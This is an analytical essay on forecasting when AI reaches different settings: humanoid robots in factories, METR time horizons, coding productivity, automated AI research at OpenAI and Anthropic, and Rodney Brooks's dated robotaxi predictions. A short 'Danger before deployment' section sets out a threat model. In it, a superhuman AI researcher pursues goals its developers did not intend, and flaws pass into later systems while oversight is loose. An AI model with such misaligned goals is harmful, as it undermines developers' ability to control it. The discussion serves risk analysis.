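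One of the longest pilots took place at BMW's factory in South Carolina. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in about 1,250 hours of work, spread over some eleven months. That is about 72 parts an hour. The robots placed the parts in a fixture so that conventional robots could weld them, which is useful work but far from mixed assembly. Figure's target was a shift with no human intervention, but that doesn't show how often people had to step in.

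Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). GXO pays for this work, which makes it better evidence of value than a free trial. But Digit started there in mid-2024, so it has probably averaged a few hundred crates per working day.

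Figure has also released an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages. The robot turned packages to expose their barcodes and flattened plastic ones so that a scanner could read them. It was right about 95% of the time and worked at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. Rivière and Denain argue that robots can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, though, 20 hours of work equals only five hours of a person's. To match a person's eight-hour shift, the robot would have to reach at least 40% of human speed.

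Many humanoids also need more help than these demonstrations suggest. LiveNews.co.nz reports that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. A company that replaces a factory worker with a remote operator may not save any labour.

Forecasts for humanoids are much bolder than those for ordinary robots. Bank of America's researchers expect companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, though the machines have barely begun to do commercial work. The 2030 figure is higher than the number of industrial robots expected in 2029. Some of the jump from 7,000 to 90,000 may be a difference in counting, since the 7,000 leaves out consumer models. Even within the bank's forecast, shipments would have to double about every 13 months from 2026 to 2030.

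### How much AI manufacturers use

AI can also enter a factory as software that schedules production, checks quality or predicts when a machine will break. In early May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure was 39.7% for information companies, 33.9% for finance and insurance, and around 14% for retailers. Manufacturing ranks in the lower half of industries nationally, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. It may be catching up, since the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) shows that workers' use of generative AI has grown faster in manufacturing than in the four other industries it compares.

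These rates depend heavily on how firms are weighted, and also on the survey's wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of 18% for the previous winter when all firms count equally, but 32% when they are weighted by number of employees. Until November 2025, the survey question covered AI used to produce goods or services. It now covers any business function, so a manufacturer counts as a user even if it uses AI only to draft emails and not on its production line.

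McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied AI use on the production line. They helped the Census Bureau design questions for a compulsory 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, which 68% of plants answered. About 23% of plants used some form of AI, but on average they relied on it for only a small part of their work. The survey predates ChatGPT, so "AI" here means systems such as machine vision and forecasting models trained on data.

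### The J-curve inside a factory

McElheran and colleagues tested whether AI made plants more productive. Well-run plants are more likely to adopt a new technology, which tends to make simple comparisons overstate its benefits, so the study controlled for each plant's size, industry, equipment, management practices and other digital tools. With these controls, a plant that used one standard deviation more AI produced 1.33% less from the same labour, equipment and materials.

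The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing plants whose managers said a lack of AI expertise held back its use with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this difference affected productivity only through the use of AI, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. They apply that figure only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, not to companies that would have adopted AI anyway.

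Even with that limit, 44% looks too large to rely on. Plants that didn't report a lack of expertise used only about 8% more AI on the study's scale, so the method multiplies the productivity difference between the two groups roughly twelvefold. It would multiply any error in that difference too, for example if managers who had never seriously considered AI were less likely to say they lacked the skills for it. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the researchers found losses on average across a range of methods.

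The early adopters did better later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. The J-curve is named for this pattern of an early fall followed by growth. But the later figures cover only firms that survived, and the researchers don't know exactly when each adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

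Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management habits that had worked, such as tracking problems and reviewing targets with workers. Plants that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. This looks a lot like electrification on a smaller scale, when new factories had an advantage because they had less to undo.

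*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a J-curve in the profit margins of large American companies outside technology between 2016 and 2025, but no clear one among technology companies. Technology companies may have had less to reorganise. Companies outside technology may also have adopted more AI when they expected to gain most from it, which would make the later gains look bigger than they were.

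### What holds factories back

Low reliability is the main obstacle for robots that handle varied objects. It matters much less for welding robots, which have been reliable for decades, or for mobile robots, which can stop and wait in uncertain situations.

Plant managers mention cost more than any other obstacle. In the 2021 survey, about 43% said it had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Robots cost more than the price of the machine, because engineers also have to build fixtures and program each movement. A workshop that makes fifty of an item can't spread those costs the way a carmaker can over a million welds.

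Only about 1% of plant managers blamed uncertainty about regulations or standards, in sharp contrast with medicine and taxis. This is one reason not to assume that an adoption delay in one field will apply to another. Humanoids may be an exception, because safety standards for them are still unsettled. Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe, but a two-legged robot will fall over and might hit someone.

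The need to reorganise work probably explains much of the rest. About 28% of managers had trouble finding a use for AI, which suggests that they were trying to fit it into their existing factories. Companies that redesign the building can get more from the same machines. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors with robots in its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of its national online orders. A new factory can avoid much of this problem, as Waymo did, but an old one has to keep producing during the change.

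### Whether robot learning will shorten the wait

Robots used to need a separate program for every task. Many companies now start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it with examples of the task. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with training a specialist model for each task. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the adapted model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks, so factories may soon be able to spend much less on preparing robots for each new task.

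Optimists can also point to how quickly robots have beaten expectations. The designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult everyday tasks, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots from Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, and most of the tasks took less than nine hours of new training data.

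Its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time, however. Reaching the 99% that warehouses expect would mean cutting failures from 48 in 100 to 1 in 100, which takes between five and six halvings. That would take almost three years if failures halved every six months, and more than five if they halved every year. Nobody knows the true rate, and the last few failures may be harder to remove than the first. DYNA Robotics has shown that very high reliability is possible when the task is narrow and the objects are much alike. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% of them were good enough.

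Sceptics doubt that robots will soon cope with variety. Stanford's AI Index found that they fail at about 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, but most factories are far more orderly than homes. Rodney Brooks has long expected dexterous robot hands to arrive late. Progress is also hard to measure, because testing a robot requires real equipment and someone to reset the scene after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to compare robot models for a public ranking but often left some assigned comparisons unfinished, which may have distorted the results.

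It is unclear whether the rapid progress of general AI models will carry over to robots. Anthropic has tested its models as supervisors of robot controllers, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Newer models are better at noticing when a movement is about to fail. The supervised robot still usually does worse than the controller by itself, although the strongest models help with tasks that the controller can't do alone. So far, supervision by better general models has brought the capability date for handling objects forward only a little. These models could help more in other ways, such as writing control software or designing training data.

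Even much better robot hands might change some factories very little. Rivière and Denain describe the view that big manufacturers have already given the repetitive handwork to fixed machines and left people with jobs that need judgement, so the improvement would be useful but not transformative. Small workshops have never made enough of any one product to justify a robot, so a robot that could learn a new job in a day and then do it reliably would bring their forecast dates for automation forward the most.

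## Software and AI research: the strongest case for a single date

People can start using a new AI capability sooner in software than in taxis, medicine or factories. A programmer can use a new model on the day its developer releases it, and the developer's own staff can start earlier, while a workshop that wants a robot has to wait for somebody to build, deliver and install it. Some forecasters also expect advances in software to determine the timing in those other fields, because AI that can do AI research would speed up progress everywhere. If they are right, we could learn most of what we need to know from a single date.

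### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in software is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write such a curve is

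P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where P is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

Suppose that h is 27 hours and k is 1. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, but 99% of the time only at tasks that take about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

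Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, so an agent with a horizon of two hours doesn't work for two hours. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

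*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

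METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. The data needed to check this aren't public.

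Even METR's staff have found the trend hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, when she had joined METR, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original 24, although the tasks have changed and the companies may have better models they haven't released.

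### What the horizon leaves out

METR acknowledges that its tasks cover little of ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and most can be checked automatically. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

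METR therefore added some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasts of automated AI research because choosing what to test is a large part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on problems with checkable answers.

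METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons in software with those in fields such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found exponential growth in the other fields too, but from very different starting points. Models at the time could handle coding and reasoning tasks of an hour or more, but their horizon for operating a computer through its screen was only a few minutes. Its measurements are now out of date, but METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

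If two fields start a hundredfold apart and both double every 3.6 months, the trailing field is about two years behind, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. If both double every year, it is between six and seven years behind. A forecaster who expects the fast rate everywhere can reasonably use one date for both fields, at least for capability.

### Twice the code, but not twice the software

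Programmers have adopted AI quickly, so their work should show whether greater use leads to greater output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed didn't rise, so the extra changes don't seem to have been careless. But the number of pull requests is close to the measure the company had told developers to double, and they can raise it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. People also have to review pull requests, and that work grows as AI writes more code.

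Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Suppose that coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 times as much work as before, so the same people can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only 56% more, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The real share of coding may not be 36%, but any step that AI doesn't speed up will limit the number of releases in the same way.

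The downloads are harder to interpret, because people may have had no use for the extra software or may not have found it yet, and downloads don't capture programs that companies write for themselves. Still, anyone who used coding activity to forecast the effect on customers would have been far too optimistic, because most of the gain didn't reach users even though adoption in this field was nearly immediate.

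### AI research inside the companies

AI companies have started to publish similar figures about their own research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected a smaller increase in the overall pace of progress. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

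Two months later OpenAI published success rates for different kinds of work. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). So even within one laboratory, the date at which AI is good enough depends on the job.

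A success rate of 46% implies a time horizon of two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a stricter standard, 80% success, and calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work with the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the usual forecasts imply.

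His largest ratios are less convincing. In one comparison he uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he derives from a general index of AI ability. METR's longest measured horizon for a public model is about the same length, but at only 50% success. Some of the remaining gap exists because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them two hours might take one of METR's newcomers a day. But a company that wants to replace its researchers has to compare AI with people who know the code, so OpenAI's numbers seem more relevant here than METR's.

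Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. After studying the company for 11 weeks, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on a combined score from many tests and now gain about 29. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, though other assumptions about how hard the tests are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

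METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but described the guess as very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can't examine much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's independence and access make its conclusion worth taking seriously, but the score comes mostly from tests with checkable answers, the kind of work where AI has improved fastest.

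### The argument for one date

People who expect automated AI research to drive everything else reason roughly as follows:

1. Researchers do AI research almost entirely on computers, and an AI company needs nobody's permission to automate its own work. AI can therefore take over this job before many others.
2. A company that has automated its research can run many more AI researchers than it could hire people, so its models improve faster.
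3. Faster research soon produces AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything, including designing robots and medicines.
4. That AI also helps with its own adoption. It can prepare evidence for regulators, adapt software to each customer and plan the reorganisation of a factory.
5. The date of automated AI research therefore largely determines the later dates in every other field.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains why the second step doesn't guarantee the third. He describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. This loop may not be strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed number of computer chips.

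Suppose each improvement leads to another that is 0.8 times as large. The improvements are then 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and they add up to 5 times the first, so the loop gives progress a large boost and then fades. If each is 1.2 times as large as the last, they keep growing until something else limits them.

Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling in speed without any obvious shortage of computing power counts against the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. Researchers still need chips for their experiments, though, and a shortage could slow progress later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, which extra labour cannot replace. The argument for a single date therefore depends on progress continuing to accelerate strongly after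 automation, as well as on automation happening early.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers mistook 2027 for their expected date.

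The group's current forecasts concern two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI, even if those people were the best in the world. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 refers to TED-AI, so even they allow for a wait between the two milestones.

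Their biggest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
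| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up of research for each point of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods rely on what has happened at Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, and including it would make the date earlier.

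The group's dates have moved a lot. In AI Futures Project's April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The same group now expects SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledged huge weaknesses in forecasting an automated coder from METR's horizons. Nobody knows how long a horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

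These changes are a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but they also show the risk of relying on a single date. If the SAR forecast is off by three years, every forecast that depends on it will be wrong in the same direction.

### Danger before deployment

Another argument for a single date doesn't depend on AI spreading. A company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and forecasts of taxi rides or hospital purchases give no warning of that.

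Lifland and colleagues worry about this stage in particular. They think AI companies aren't on track to make SAR pursue the goals its developers intend. If a company then used SAR to build the next generation of AI, flaws in its goals could pass into more powerful systems before anyone outside the company had used one. They also think China could probably steal the method for training SAR, and perhaps the model itself. A delay in adoption would not protect society from either danger.

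For this purpose, forecasters should use the date when a capability first exists inside the leading laboratory. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons for public models may put that date too late, since companies often have stronger models that they haven't released. There may still be several dates to forecast, because a model might be able to break into computer networks years before or after it can run a research programme, and each danger calls for different precautions.

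The danger also depends on what the laboratory allows the model to do. A model that needs a person's approval for each experiment is less dangerous than the same model running thousands of experiments overnight with access to the company's code. Better security could make theft harder without changing the model. So even here, people need to know about supervision and scale as well as capability.

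### What faster research could not hurry

The argument's fourth step holds only if faster AI research shortens the delays in the other fields. It would shorten some of those delays much more than others.

Clinical trials would probably change slowly. The MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography took about five years, and the researchers spent roughly the first four enrolling women or waiting to see who developed cancer between screenings. Perfect AI analysts could have saved only the final year or so. AI might eventually predict results well enough for regulators to accept smaller or shorter trials, but regulators would want to check those predictions against real patients first.

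Permits depend on people too. AI could write a taxi company's application in an afternoon, and a safer car would make it more persuasive. But neither would have forced New York's governor to keep a proposal she had decided to withdraw, or changed Medicare's rule that a physician must make the final reading of a scan. Faster progress could even add to regulators' backlog, because a regulator that approves one version may have to examine the next a few months later.

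The case for a single date is less clear for factories. Much more capable AI could design cheaper robots, and buyers might order far more if each robot could do any job in the building. Manufacturers would still have to make the motors and expand the assembly plants. AI could help plan and perhaps direct that work, so robot makers' current forecasts are a poor guide to what would happen after SAR, but robot production couldn't grow as quickly as software can be copied.

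Physical experiments also take time. The Toyota Research Institute ran nearly all its robot trials in simulation, which shows how many physical trials software can already replace. But a simulation is only useful if it matches the world, and checking that requires physical measurements. AI researchers also have to wait for experiments, because a training run takes time on a fixed number of chips.

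The single-date argument is most promising when it comes to reorganising work. Most AI tools do part of a job, so an employer has to rearrange the rest around them. AI that could do a remote employee's entire job would require much less rearranging, and new companies could build themselves around it, as Waymo did. People who think timelines depend on adoption would reply that established employers still have to trust the AI, and somebody has to accept liability for its mistakes.

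Reliability should improve too, at least in software. For vehicles and robots, engineers will still need evidence from roads and factories that failures have become rare.

### A laboratory is also a setting

A forecast for SAR specifies all five parts of a deployment context. The task is AI research, and the place is one leading company with its own code and chips. People don't have to supervise the work, the company already has legal permission, and the scale is enough to replace all its researchers. So when the AI Futures Project gives a date for SAR, it is forecasting for a single setting, though an important one.

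The date may differ even between laboratories. OpenAI is aiming for 2028, and its published success rates look far less advanced than METR's account of Anthropic, but the companies measure different things, so it isn't clear how much of this difference is real. SAR also requires AI to meet the standard in every part of research that matters, so its date depends on the last part to get there. One of those parts is choosing what to study, and the rapid growth of time horizons gives little information about it.

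Outsiders may not know when a company reaches this milestone, because its definition depends on what the company would prefer to give up, which nobody can observe unless the company faces that choice. A forecaster would need checkable resolution criteria, such as a company running its research for three months with no human researchers and no loss of speed.

The best reply is that this setting is unlike the others because they depend on it. A taxi service in Phoenix has almost no effect on breast screening in Ireland, but automated AI research could affect both. The dates in different settings would then share a cause and move closer to perfect step. For any setting that AI hasn't already reached, a forecaster could write

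date of use = date of automated AI research + further wait in that setting.

How well a single date works for every setting depends on whether the date of automated research or the further wait in each setting is more uncertain. Suppose the date of automated research has a standard deviation of six years, the further wait in a particular setting has a standard deviation of two years, and the two are independent. The variances are 36 and 4, so the shared date accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variance in that setting's date, and a single global date would be very useful.

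If new evidence reduced the uncertainty about automated research to one year, the variances would become 1 and 4, and the shared date would account for only 20% of the total. If the AI Futures Project is right that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, a hospital or a taxi regulator is mostly uncertain about how long the wait will be afterwards. For them, the case for a single date therefore gets weaker as that date becomes more certain.

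They would learn more from two conditional forecasts, such as the chance of unsupervised scan reading by 2032 if SAR arrives in 2027, and the chance if it hasn't arrived by 2030. If the two probabilities are far apart, the hospital should follow news from AI laboratories closely. If they are nearly the same, it should pay more attention to insurers and Medicare.

There is little evidence yet about how far apart the dates should be. AI research at Anthropic was apparently speeding up in 2026 while growth in Waymo's rides slowed. But the speed-up was recent and far from full automation, so it is unlikely to have affected the supply of taxis yet. If SAR arrives in 2027, it will be easier to judge how much the other dates depend on it, because the forecasts for taxis, screening and robots should then move noticeably earlier within a few years.

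## Rodney Brooks's predictions of 2018, dated setting by setting

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the cleaning-robot company iRobot. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he gave separate dates for taxis with fixed stops and taxis that stop anywhere, rather than one date for self-driving cars. He also gave dates for robots in homes and much else. He published the list on January 1, 2018, and promised to score himself every January until 2050. It is one of the few forecasts by setting that are old enough to check.

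### The labels and the record

Brooks used three labels. NET 2032 means "no earlier than" 2032, BY 2031 means the event will have happened by then, and NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, giving a window. A reader involved with Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether the dates marked a 50% chance. Brooks answered that he was 100% sure the events would not happen earlier. He did not use NET dates to give a probability for any later year.

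He expected driverless taxis to start in small areas of a few cities, perhaps only at certain hours and in good weather. His main taxi predictions were:

| Driverless taxi service | Brooks's date | Record up to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022, later shown as NET 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Wrong if suburbs count, otherwise right |
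| Ten major US cities, over wider areas | NET 2025 | Waymo reached ten in February 2026 | Right |
| 50 of the 100 largest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo had 15 cities by October 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| One major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the service area | NET 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Disputed |
| Every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | No public service in either | Open |

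The first date was NET 2022 in the original post and still NET 2022 three years later, but *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) lists it as NET 2021 without explanation. This was probably a copying mistake, since Brooks later wrote that he had never changed the original text. The change doesn't affect his own score, because he doesn't count the Phoenix service. For someone who does, it reduces his error from about 15 months to three.

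The ten-city date was close. When Waymo reached ten markets, four were at first open only to a limited number of riders, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets* (2026). Brooks also required "extended geography" without defining it, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that Waymo doesn't cover all of any city it serves. Neither point changes the score, because a stricter reading only makes the event later.

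Waymo would have to open in at least 35 more of the largest cities by the end of 2027 for the 50-city prediction to fail. It opened in ten during the first ten months of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks declared the prediction correct in July, 18 months early, which seems safe.

Brooks divided his forecast for a home robot by stage of development. The robot had to get around "just about any US home", including its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture.

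| Stage | Brooks's date | Record up to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | None, according to Brooks | Probably right |
| Expensive product | NET 2030 | Not on sale | Open |
| Affordable product | NET 2035 | Not on sale | Open |

Brooks never specified how many homes a demonstration had to cover, so a more lenient judge could score the first stage differently. In February 2026, Epoch AI's reviewers rated tidying a bedroom as validated in the laboratory, but a bedroom is much easier than a whole house with stairs. In July, Brooks wrote that his two product dates were "in real danger" because nobody had yet managed the demonstration. A delay can't make a NET date wrong, so he must also have expected the products to arrive around 2030 and 2035.

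Brooks expected software to move from the laboratory into use much faster than home robots. For a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns, he allowed two years between a demonstration (no earlier than 2023) and deployment (2025), because millions of homes already had devices such as the Amazon Echo. He allowed the home robot four years after a demonstration to become an expensive product and nine to become an affordable one. He was right to expect a difference, but even two years was too long for software. ChatGPT, which met much of his description, came out in November 2022 and was in wide use within months.

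### Whether a car with remote help is driverless

Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, and that it had arrived eight years early. He added a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the prediction wrong. The verdict is for achievements that look like what companies promised but rely on people behind the scenes.

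Brooks's 2018 predictions don't mention remote staff. He added a condition about them in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), where he defined driverless as having no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Every taxi service still had safety drivers then, so he didn't add the condition to rescue a failed forecast. But a remote worker who only advises a car isn't obviously operating it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he went further and didn't count Waymo's Phoenix service as driverless because remote overseers watched the cars.

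His reason is economic, since a driverless taxi is meant to save the cost of a driver. Brooks (2024) had taken almost forty rides believing the cars were driving themselves, and he was shocked to read that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each car. Cruise's chief executive replied that the cars received remote help only 2–4% of the time, and that he believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained them.

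The economic objection is much weaker for Waymo, which has about one remote worker on duty for every 40 cars. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports that cars needed help every one or two miles, far more often than in California's latest records for Waymo, though the two figures may not be measures of the same thing.

Brooks has two better objections. One is that Waymo's app still chooses exactly where to stop. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that after a ride in August 2026, the car left him away from his house even though he spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support. This objection is fair, because his prediction specified arbitrary drop-off points. The other is that his 2018 post defined all the milestones as "viable sustainable businesses", and Waymo hasn't yet shown that it can make a profit. If he insisted on that condition, though,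 nobody would have met even the easiest of his taxi milestones.

People who disagree about this score mostly agree about what Waymo's cars can do, but not about what the setting includes, particularly how much human supervision it allows. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Gary Marcus, another critic of AI companies' claims, suggests a separate category for "remotely-assisted" driving. That would create two settings, each with its own date, and Waymo could have reached one but not the other.

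Brooks could have prevented most of the argument with a written rule in 2018. For example, the prediction might fail if, before 2032, a company did all of the following for six months in a US city of at least 500,000 people:

- let any adult hail a car at any hour within an area of at least 20 square miles;
- put no employee in the car or in another car following it;
- stopped within 50 metres of the requested point on nine rides out of ten, wherever stopping was legal;
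- used remote staff only to advise the car, with at most one on duty for every ten cars.

Waymo probably satisfies most of this rule today, and its ride records could show whether it meets the part about stopping places. Brooks's forecast would have held under a rule that allowed no remote help. Either rule would have been reasonable if he had chosen it before seeing the result. His 2021 scorecard includes nine questions for reporters that address many of the same issues, such as how many cars each remote worker monitors and whether a passenger can ask to go three metres further. But by then he was using them to judge a service that had already opened.

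He has since become less consistent. In July 2026 he agreed to count cars with remote help towards the 50-city prediction, because "the world has changed out from under me". He has not made the same allowance for the 2032 prediction, where it would count against him.

### What the separate dates revealed, and what the labels hide

Brooks did far better than the car industry. By his count in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), 18 of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017 had fallen due, and none had come true. Because he dated each setting separately, his predictions also show where he went wrong, which a single date such as "self-driving by 2030" could not have done. He expected taxis with fixed stops to spread to 50 cities before taxis anywhere could stop wherever the passenger liked. At the end of 2024, Waymo served only three cities but already let passengers in San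 Francisco stop almost wherever they liked. Perhaps a car that can handle ordinary streets needs little extra ability to stop on them, while every new city needs more cars, depots and permits.

"No earlier than" (NET) dates don't commit anyone to an order of events, as Brooks told a reader who questioned his dates for robot hands and robot dogs. But he told another reader that the likely sequence had helped him choose the dates, so it is fair to judge him on the order too.

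Brooks was also wrong about how companies would approach the problem. He expected freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars and garages where cars would park themselves, and nobody built either. His "no earlier than" dates for them were technically correct, but in 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit when no one was working on them. He blamed his hubris in assuming that others would share his ideas.

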